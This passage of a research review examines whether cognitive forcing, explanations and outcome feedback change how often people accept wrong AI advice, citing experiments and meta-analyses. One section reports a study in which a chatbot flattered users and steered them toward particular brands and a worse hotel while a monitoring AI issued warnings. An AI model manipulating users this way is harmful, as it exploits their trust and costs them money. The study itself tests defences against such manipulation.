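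The on-demand design reduced agreement mainly because people asked for advice on only 27% of the pairs. When they did ask, they followed the advice more often than when it was on screen from the start. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask when they are unsure, which makes them ready to accept whatever they see. Requiring a key press therefore meant that people saw fewer of the AI's mistakes, but also less of the correct advice that would have helped them. It did not make them more critical of the advice they read.

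More surprisingly, people who answered first ended up with more of the AI's mistakes. In 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, they made the same mistake on their own. They weren't shown the AI's answer in those cases, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. In the other 74%, they first answered correctly, then gave up that answer 16% of the time after seeing the AI contradict them. The shared mistakes and the abandoned correct answers together make up the 38% in the table.

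When the AI's wrong answer was on screen from the start, people gave that answer 28% of the time, hardly more often than they made the same mistake without the AI, so there was little overreliance for any forcing design to prevent. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people in the ordinary designs had accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increases underreliance. Yet they report that both were lower when people answered before seeing the advice than when it was shown at once. Overreliance fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of all decisions, and underreliance from 5.6% to 4.0%. But the 0.9% excludes cases in which people had already made the AI's mistake before seeing its advice, which account for another 1.9% of decisions. The 2.1% includes people who would have made the mistake without the advice. Counting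 such cases in both conditions, overreliance rises from 2.1% to 2.8% when people answer first.

Overall accuracy was 93.2% when people answered first and 92.3% when they saw the advice at once, which is not a significant difference. The AI was right about 12 times as often as it was wrong, so a small gain on its correct answers offset a much larger loss on its mistakes. The results for those mistakes come from only nine pairs of faces, three for each person in each condition.

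In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, and for half of the pairs of faces they could ask for the model's similarity score. They asked for it more often when the AI was wrong (20% of the time) than when it was right (12%), which suggests that they had some sense of which answers to doubt. Agreement with the AI dropped mainly when its advice was correct, although the abstract says that this design reduced overreliance. The regression also shows no sign that people rejected more wrong advice when they asked for a score than when it was always on screen. People who asked were probably sceptical already, so the score may have changed little.

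### Questions about an AI's plan

Forcing can also come after people have seen the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to review GPT-4o's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts it produced from them. The tasks included analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps.

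The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. The control group clicked a button to proceed. The second group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. The third chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. The fourth did both exercises. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted participants as overreliant if they accepted a plan that contained an error.

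This study was very different from the meal experiment. Participants never did the task themselves, and they rated the plan and draft before the forcing exercise began. The control group also had to give that first rating, so they too had to stop and form a judgment.

People who examined assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, and people who considered changes had the highest. The difference was significant (p = .008), and its published effect size corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points if people missed between 20% and 80% of the errors. But no forcing design differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that examining assumptions leads to less overreliance than considering changes, but its comparison of overreliance rates doesn't establish that either exercise is better than no exercise.

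People who examined assumptions also had the lowest rate of underreliance, so they don't seem to have become suspicious of every plan. We would expect this if they had become better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. But none of the differences in underreliance was significant, and only two of the five plans were free of errors, one of them for a short warm-up task.

The group that examined assumptions had the highest accuracy in the raw data. But when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, examining assumptions appeared to lower the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with the control group (p = .002). One possible reason is that the regression predicts inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. That would also explain why it gives tasks with planted errors higher odds of accurate feedback, although people did worse on those tasks in the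 raw data. If the labels are reversed, examining assumptions did beat the control group. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the adjusted result can't be used as evidence for or against examining assumptions.

The better exercise also gave people more information. For each step of the plan, GPT-4o wrote a likely assumption and a false alternative, and participants could choose between them or write their own. The questions about changes came from a fixed template and contained no such help. Someone who read that a step assumed something untrue could have spotted the error without thinking any harder than people in the other groups. In a separate interview study with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The exercise led this person to notice that the plan assumed information missing from the source document.

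Forcing had fewer drawbacks here than in 2021. The four groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the tasks overall (p = .39). People rated the combined exercise as more helpful than either exercise alone, although it did not produce significantly better feedback.

### Warnings that require a reply

*AI Watchdog* describes a test of forcing in conversations where an AI tried to manipulate people. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured particular brands or used other tactics to steer their choices. One choice could leave them overpaying for a lower-rated hotel.

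A second AI system monitored the conversation. In one condition, it displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. In another, people also had to write a reply to the warning. In two more conditions, people received an explanation of the manipulation tactics beforehand, with or without a writing exercise. A control group had no protection. Each condition had 30 people.

The control group followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. People who saw only the warning followed 53.7%, a significant reduction (p = .004). People who also had to reply followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without the writing exercise.

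The two warning conditions differed only in the forced reply, and there was no sign that it helped. A nine-point difference between groups of 30 could easily be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't show that the reply did harm either. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have left people with less attention for scrutinising the chatbot's manipulative message, but they didn't measure attention.

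Every recommendation in the analysis involved manipulation, so the experiment can't show how a warning or a forced reply affects people's use of good advice. Following a steered recommendation also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some of these choices were matters of taste.

### One question for students

Nguyen and Do found that cognitive forcing made students in Vietnam more likely to accept a wrong answer. The students answered a multiple-choice question about a passage and were shown a language model's argument for one of the wrong options. Of the 42 students who had to answer before seeing the model's answer, 64% ended up choosing that option, compared with 35% of the 49 who saw it at once.

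Chance in the choices alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p is about .005), but the gap is weak evidence about forcing in general. The experiment used only one question and one piece of advice, which was wrong. The groups may also have differed from the start. Among the students who answered first, 40% chose the model's option before they saw any advice, a larger share than among the students who saw the model's argument immediately. Either the argument had no effect on that second group, or the two groups weren't alike. Students were supposed to enter a condition at random by picking the top option in a shuffled list, but nothing seems to have stopped them from picking another.

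Still, the share of students in the forced group who chose the wrong option rose from 40% to 64% after they read the model's argument. Committing to an answer first did not protect them from being persuaded, just as it did not stop some people in the face-matching experiment from giving up correct answers.

### Successes and failures compared

The same type of forcing has worked in some studies and failed in others. Asking for people's own answer first was one of the three designs behind the fall in overreliance in the meal experiment, but people who answered first ended up with more of the AI's mistakes in the face-matching task and the student study. Making people reflect on a plan's assumptions worked better than making them imagine changes to it, and making them reply to a warning had no detectable benefit. In the face-matching task, the AI's answer was also hidden from people who answered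 first whenever it agreed with theirs, so people who always see the advice might respond differently.

The task seems to matter more. Forcing can reduce overreliance only if people are already accepting many wrong recommendations and could catch them by thinking harder. Both conditions held in the meal experiment. In the face-matching task, people seldom followed wrong advice unless they would have made the same mistake on their own, and in the psychiatric task, thinking harder may not have helped people tell which recommendations were wrong. The manipulation experiment fits this account less well. People followed most of the steered recommendations and could have caught some by comparing prices and ratings, but the forced reply didn't clearly help. Perhaps the warning had already alerted everyone who was willing to reconsider.

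Differences between populations can't explain much of the variation, because the partial-explanation, face-matching and writing experiments all recruited people through Prolific and still produced different results. The evidence on Need for Cognition is more consistent. People with high scores benefited more from the explanations in the partial-explanation experiments, and the forcing designs in the psychiatric study failed particularly among people with low scores. Both findings fit Buçinca and colleagues' suggestion that forcing helps people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, which their own data had left uncertain. But the partial-explanation result concerns AI explanations in general, so it may reflect how well people use information rather than how they respond to forcing.

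The evidence does not settle whether forcing improves discrimination, meaning how well people tell the AI's correct answers from its mistakes. The best evidence that it does is still the modest rise in d′ in the meal experiment. In the writing experiment, people who examined assumptions had lower rates of both overreliance and underreliance than the control group, which also suggests better discrimination, but neither difference was significant. In the face-matching task, forcing clearly changed how often people agreed with the AI but had no detectable effect on discrimination.

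If forcing only makes people agree with the AI less often, it improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong often enough. The on-demand design in the face-matching task lowered agreement by an estimated 0.6 percentage points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. With those effects, it would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 91% of the time, but this AI was right 92.5% of the time. In the meal experiment, the threshold was about 80%. A forcing design that improves an organisation's decisions could therefore make them slightly worse once the organisation adopts a more accurate model.

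## Meta-analyses and the effect of study design

Most experiments on explanations are too small to detect a change of a few percentage points in how often people accept wrong advice. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones, so it can detect smaller effects. In three meta-analyses, explanations added little or nothing to people's performance on average. But all three pooled overall performance, which doesn't measure overreliance separately.

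### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people classified cases. The comparison of AI advice with and without explanations covers 7,706 participants. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). Accuracy in experiments like these typically has a standard deviation of 5 to 12 percentage points, so the gain is about half a percentage point to one point.

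Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were unclear random assignment and the exclusion of many participants. The average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). Haag's ratings were also lenient, since a study could count as low-risk even if its researchers hadn't published an analysis plan in advance. However, a test for publication bias gave no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

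The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = .49). The average effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have to change for the AI to give another answer. The interval for counterfactual explanations runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so real differences between the types could still exist. Haag's analysis covered only these three types, so it leaves out written arguments from language models, which have provided some of the best evidence that explanations increase overreliance.

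Haag reports that explanations improved performance compared with AI advice alone in the study by Bansal and colleagues, but the study found no such improvement. This error doesn't necessarily affect the averages, which Haag calculated from the studies' numbers.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had found a similar average with much less data. Across 11 comparisons, the average effect of explanations on accuracy was 0.07 standard deviations (−0.15 to 0.30). The researchers also estimated that the true effect in an individual experiment could range from −0.59 to 0.74. An explanation in a new setting could therefore do considerable good or harm even if the average effect is near zero.

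The average in Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis depends heavily on one result from a diabetes task, in which 15 people who saw examples outscored people with advice alone by 1.36 standard deviations. Without that result, and with the other weights unchanged, the average would be about 0.01. The result is also doubtful, because Schemmer and colleagues write that the original experiment found no significant difference, but the interval they calculated for it (0.40 to 2.32) excludes zero. They had to read many standard deviations off charts, which might explain the mismatch.

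Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations. Comparisons of advice with and without such a score carry about a fifth of the weight in their average. They therefore excluded the study by Bansal and colleagues from their comparison of advice with and without explanations, because everyone who received advice in that study also saw a confidence score.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, and whether the AI explained its output did not significantly change that gap. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares results across experiments that also differ in task, AI and participants.

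| Analysis | Comparison | Results pooled | Average difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | Explained advice against advice alone | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Haag, without high-risk studies | Explained advice against advice alone | 59 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against advice alone | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Explained advice against no help | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
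| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against no help | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

People do much better with AI help than without it, and most of that benefit comes from the advice itself.

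### What a gain in accuracy can hide

Accuracy can rise along with overreliance, as in the worked example of a persuasive explanation. In a task with two possible answers, if the AI is right with probability p, then

change in accuracy = p × (change in acceptance of correct advice) − (1 − p) × (change in acceptance of wrong advice).

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and explanations raise accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is about 0.09 standard deviations in a typical experiment. Very different changes in behaviour would produce that gain:

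| Change in acceptance of correct advice | Change in acceptance of wrong advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +3.5 points | +10 points | +0.8 points |
| +1 point | none | +0.8 points |
| none | −4 points | +0.8 points |

Haag's average is therefore compatible with a large increase in overreliance, no change, or a modest reduction. More studies of accuracy would narrow the interval around 0.09 but would not show which of these is happening.

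Some of the pooled experiments show changes that an accuracy score doesn't capture. Schemmer and colleagues describe one by Carton and colleagues, in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Highlighting the words behind the AI's judgment left accuracy almost unchanged, but people tended to miss more toxic comments and flag fewer harmless ones by mistake, perhaps because they paid less attention to the text that wasn't highlighted. In the diabetes experiment, by van der Waa and colleagues, explanations also made people accept more wrong advice.

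Schemmer and colleagues concluded from the nine articles in their analysis that explanations can easily make people accept more advice. Only one of the nine reported that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In that experiment, people judged whether meals contained more than a certain amount of fat. Examples of similar meals helped them spot the AI's errors, but they preferred and trusted rule-based explanations. Nine articles are only a rough guide, but they suggest that some of the small average gain in accuracy comes from greater acceptance.

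Much of the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests underreliance rather than overreliance. The combination of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone mainly when the AI was more accurate than the people (−0.54). When the people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (+0.46). Someone who accepted every recommendation would match the AI's accuracy, so people who score below a stronger AI must have lost more by rejecting its correct advice than they gained by rejecting its mistakes.

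In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, for example, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's help. For every 100 reviews, the people with the AI's help rejected about four more correct recommendations than wrong ones. They may also have accepted many wrong recommendations, but that isn't why they were less accurate than the AI.

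Rare errors can do very serious harm in settings such as radiology or bail decisions, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight errors by their severity. On such a measure, an explanation that raised accuracy slightly could still count as harmful.

### The data a better meta-analysis would need

No known meta-analysis pools the acceptance of wrong advice separately. The closest substitute, the pooled data in *Beyond AI advice*, showed no clear pattern. The estimate that written arguments raise overreliance by about five percentage points is based on only three experiments.

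A proper analysis would need the following from each experiment:

- the number of correct and wrong recommendations people saw, and how many of each they accepted, with and without an explanation
- how often people working alone gave the AI's wrong answers
- the decisions of each participant on each case, because decisions by the same person or about the same case are not independent
- the AI's accuracy, the number of possible answers, and whether participants saw confidence scores, answered first or received feedback

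Analysts would have to pool the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice together. Medical researchers do something similar when they combine studies of a diagnostic test, because a laboratory can catch more disease just by calling more results positive. Similarly, an explanation that makes people sceptical of all advice would look successful if analysts examined only wrong advice.

Twenty experiments could be enough to distinguish a five-point increase in overreliance from no effect. Suppose each has 100 people per group who see four wrong recommendations, and people accept about half of them. If decisions were independent, one experiment would measure the effect with a margin of error of about seven points. If the true effect varied between experiments with a standard deviation of five points, 20 experiments would reduce the margin of error for the average to about three points. Haag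 found 33 suitable studies, so researchers have probably already collected enough data.

Records of individual decisions are hard to obtain. Haag had to exclude eight articles because their authors didn't reply to requests for standard deviations, which are much simpler data. Using only published figures could bias the results, because researchers may report the split between correct and wrong advice mainly when it shows something interesting. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a public repository for raw data from experiments on people and AI, which would solve both problems if researchers used it.

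The analysis would also need experiments with an advice-only condition, and many experiments lack one. Haag excluded 82 articles because they did not compare explained advice with either advice alone or unaided work.

### Outcome feedback

Even a perfect meta-analysis is limited by the designs of the experiments it pools. These experiments commonly withhold outcome feedback, so participants never learn whether the AI was right. An explanation that refers to irrelevant details might be a useful warning, but people can learn this only if they find out that such explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

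Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for design features that help people learn. A typical study had 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback. Berger and colleagues also cite a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which only six gave feedback.

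The experiments also differ from ordinary work in their settings and incentives. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, and Berger and colleagues could confirm that participants earned more for better performance in only 141 of them. Without that incentive, participants have less reason to check for mistakes.

The researchers then compared results with and without feedback. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, they used Hedges' g, a standardized mean difference corrected for small samples. It is positive when people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

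| Results | Number | g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

In studies with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). The data were about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference in these studies as if it made none. In studies without explanations, the data slightly favoured no difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

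That conclusion goes further than the data allow. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that randomly assigned feedback, so the comparison is between studies that differ in many other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments. They repeated the analysis accounting for the characteristics Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. But this doesn't rule out the effect of studies differing in several characteristics at once.

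There is especially little evidence on explanations combined with feedback. Berger and colleagues list ten studies with feedback, only four of which also tested explanations. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI were about equally accurate on the cases used, which gave people working with the AI a good chance of outperforming either alone. They did so with or without explanations, so the explanations contributed little to that success.

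Another of the four, by Alufaisan and colleagues, had people predict whether defendants would reoffend. According to the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, accuracy was 60.0% for people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation and 63.9% for people who saw the advice alone. In Alufaisan and colleagues' income-prediction task, accuracy was three points higher with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations generally helped once people had feedback, these within-study comparisons should have shown a benefit more consistently.

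Feedback also doesn't seem to prevent overreliance. Bansal and colleagues gave it after every answer, so a lack of feedback can't explain the original finding.

Part of the reason may be that people see few AI mistakes to learn from. Someone who sees 30 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time sees six errors. That is enough to notice that the AI is fallible, but probably not enough to learn what its explanations look like when it is wrong. Berger and colleagues found signs of learning in three datasets that recorded every decision. Participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals. That would improve their scores, but it doesn't show that they became better at catching errors.

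### An experiment that assigned feedback at random

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, randomly assigned both feedback and explanations. The 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They first made all their estimates without help, then saw an AI's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers chose a task in which AI does better than people.

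One third of the participants saw no explanation, one third saw which factors mattered most to the model overall, and one third saw which factors mattered for the couple in question. After each final estimate, half of each group also learned what the couple had decided.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

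A person who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and moves to 55% has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its estimate. It is about 1.3 if they overshoot to 80%, and about −0.3 if they move away from the AI to 30%.

Ahn and colleagues found that neither kind of explanation reliably increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice. Feedback did, and its effect was larger. The results for explanations count against the idea that they are generally persuasive in themselves. The experiment was much larger than most, and the results were similar for people recruited through two platforms.

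Feedback improved people's predictions only slightly, though. Some people who received feedback overshot the AI's estimate, and others moved away from it. When people followed the AI and its estimate turned out worse than their own first one, they trusted the AI much less on later couples and often went against its advice.

Such reactions are understandable but unhelpful in this task. If an AI gives a couple a 70% chance of wanting a second date and they decline, the estimate may still have been reasonable, because three in ten such couples should decline. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Berger and colleagues similarly warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Feedback should be more useful for a book review, where the answer is definite, than for a prediction about what people will do.

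The experiment doesn't settle whether feedback changes the effect of explanations on overreliance. Ahn and colleagues chose to measure the weight of advice because it separates people's trust from the AI's accuracy, so their results can't show whether people followed good advice more than bad. A higher weight could mean more overreliance, less underreliance or both.

A more direct test would use questions with definite answers and four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. To detect whether feedback changes the effect of explanations by five points, it would need about 400 people in each group, assuming each person saw eight wrong recommendations and decisions were independent. That is about 1,600 people in total, only slightly more than Ahn and colleagues recruited.

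### Whether people could have known better

Withholding feedback also raises a question about what counts as a mistake. Berger and colleagues cite *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), in which Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that many experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the correct response. Because even an ideal reasoner couldn't identify it, they argue, researchers have no basis for concluding that people who answer wrongly are biased.

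A participant who doesn't know how accurate an AI is may be unable to tell whether to follow its advice. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a review is positive, but the AI calls it negative. If the AI is right 84% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the probability that the review is negative is about 69%, so the person should accept the advice. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the probability is about 39%, and the person should reject it.

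People learn an AI's accuracy only slowly from feedback. After 30 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Experimenters could tell people the accuracy, but Lai and Tan found that some people followed an AI more even after reading that it was right half the time.

The criticism applies to the hardest biographies, which pointed to the wrong profession, and to the face-matching task, where people didn't know how accurate the AI was and deferring to it when unsure was a reasonable guess. It doesn't apply to the mazes, because anyone willing to trace the path could find the right exit.

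A randomised comparison between people who see explanations and people who don't is still valid. If both groups lack the same information and one accepts more wrong advice, the explanations caused the difference. But this response may be more sensible than it looks, because people who know nothing about an AI's record may take a coherent explanation as evidence that it is competent. If they knew how often the AI was right, they might give the explanation less weight, and the increase in overreliance would then shrink. An experiment could test this by telling half of its participants the AI's accuracy and varying explanations separately.

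### Long series of cases

Tired participants may also rely on an AI more than people would in everyday use. Many experiments ask for 20 to 50 decisions in a row, and people may stop checking as they go on. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this by asking participants to identify people's professions from short biographies.

Each participant judged 50 biographies with an AI's advice, in ten blocks of five. Each block contained exactly one wrong recommendation, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. They randomized the order of the blocks, so harder biographies at the end can't explain a change. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks. About half of each group saw highlighted words as explanations.

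Overreliance rose over the series by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. In the single session, the average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. People also agreed more with the AI overall, by about 11 points without explanations and 7 with them. Since four fifths of the advice was correct, they must have accepted more correct advice too. They seem to have become more willing to accept any advice, either because they were tired or had come to trust the AI.

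If tiredness were the cause, short sessions should have helped, but they didn't. The regression estimate of overreliance was about 11 points higher with short sessions (p < .001). That estimate is unreliable because the regression treats the averages for successive blocks as independent, although they came from the same people. When Zhang and colleagues compared participants instead of blocks, the difference wasn't significant (p = .21). Participants also complained about returning so many times, so the short sessions may not have been less tiresome.

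Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in the comparison between participants (p = .48). Overreliance rose over time in every group except the one that did short sessions without explanations. This could mean that explanations encourage complacency even when people get regular breaks, but with only 47 participants across four groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Long series of cases could inflate the overall level of overreliance in experiments such as those with beer and book reviews, which had 50 cases each. They are less likely to cause the difference between people with and without explanations, because both groups work through the same number of cases. In the three experiments behind the five-point increase for written arguments, people saw too few cases for tiredness to explain the result. Two experiments had eight cases per person, and the used-car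 experiment had 16.
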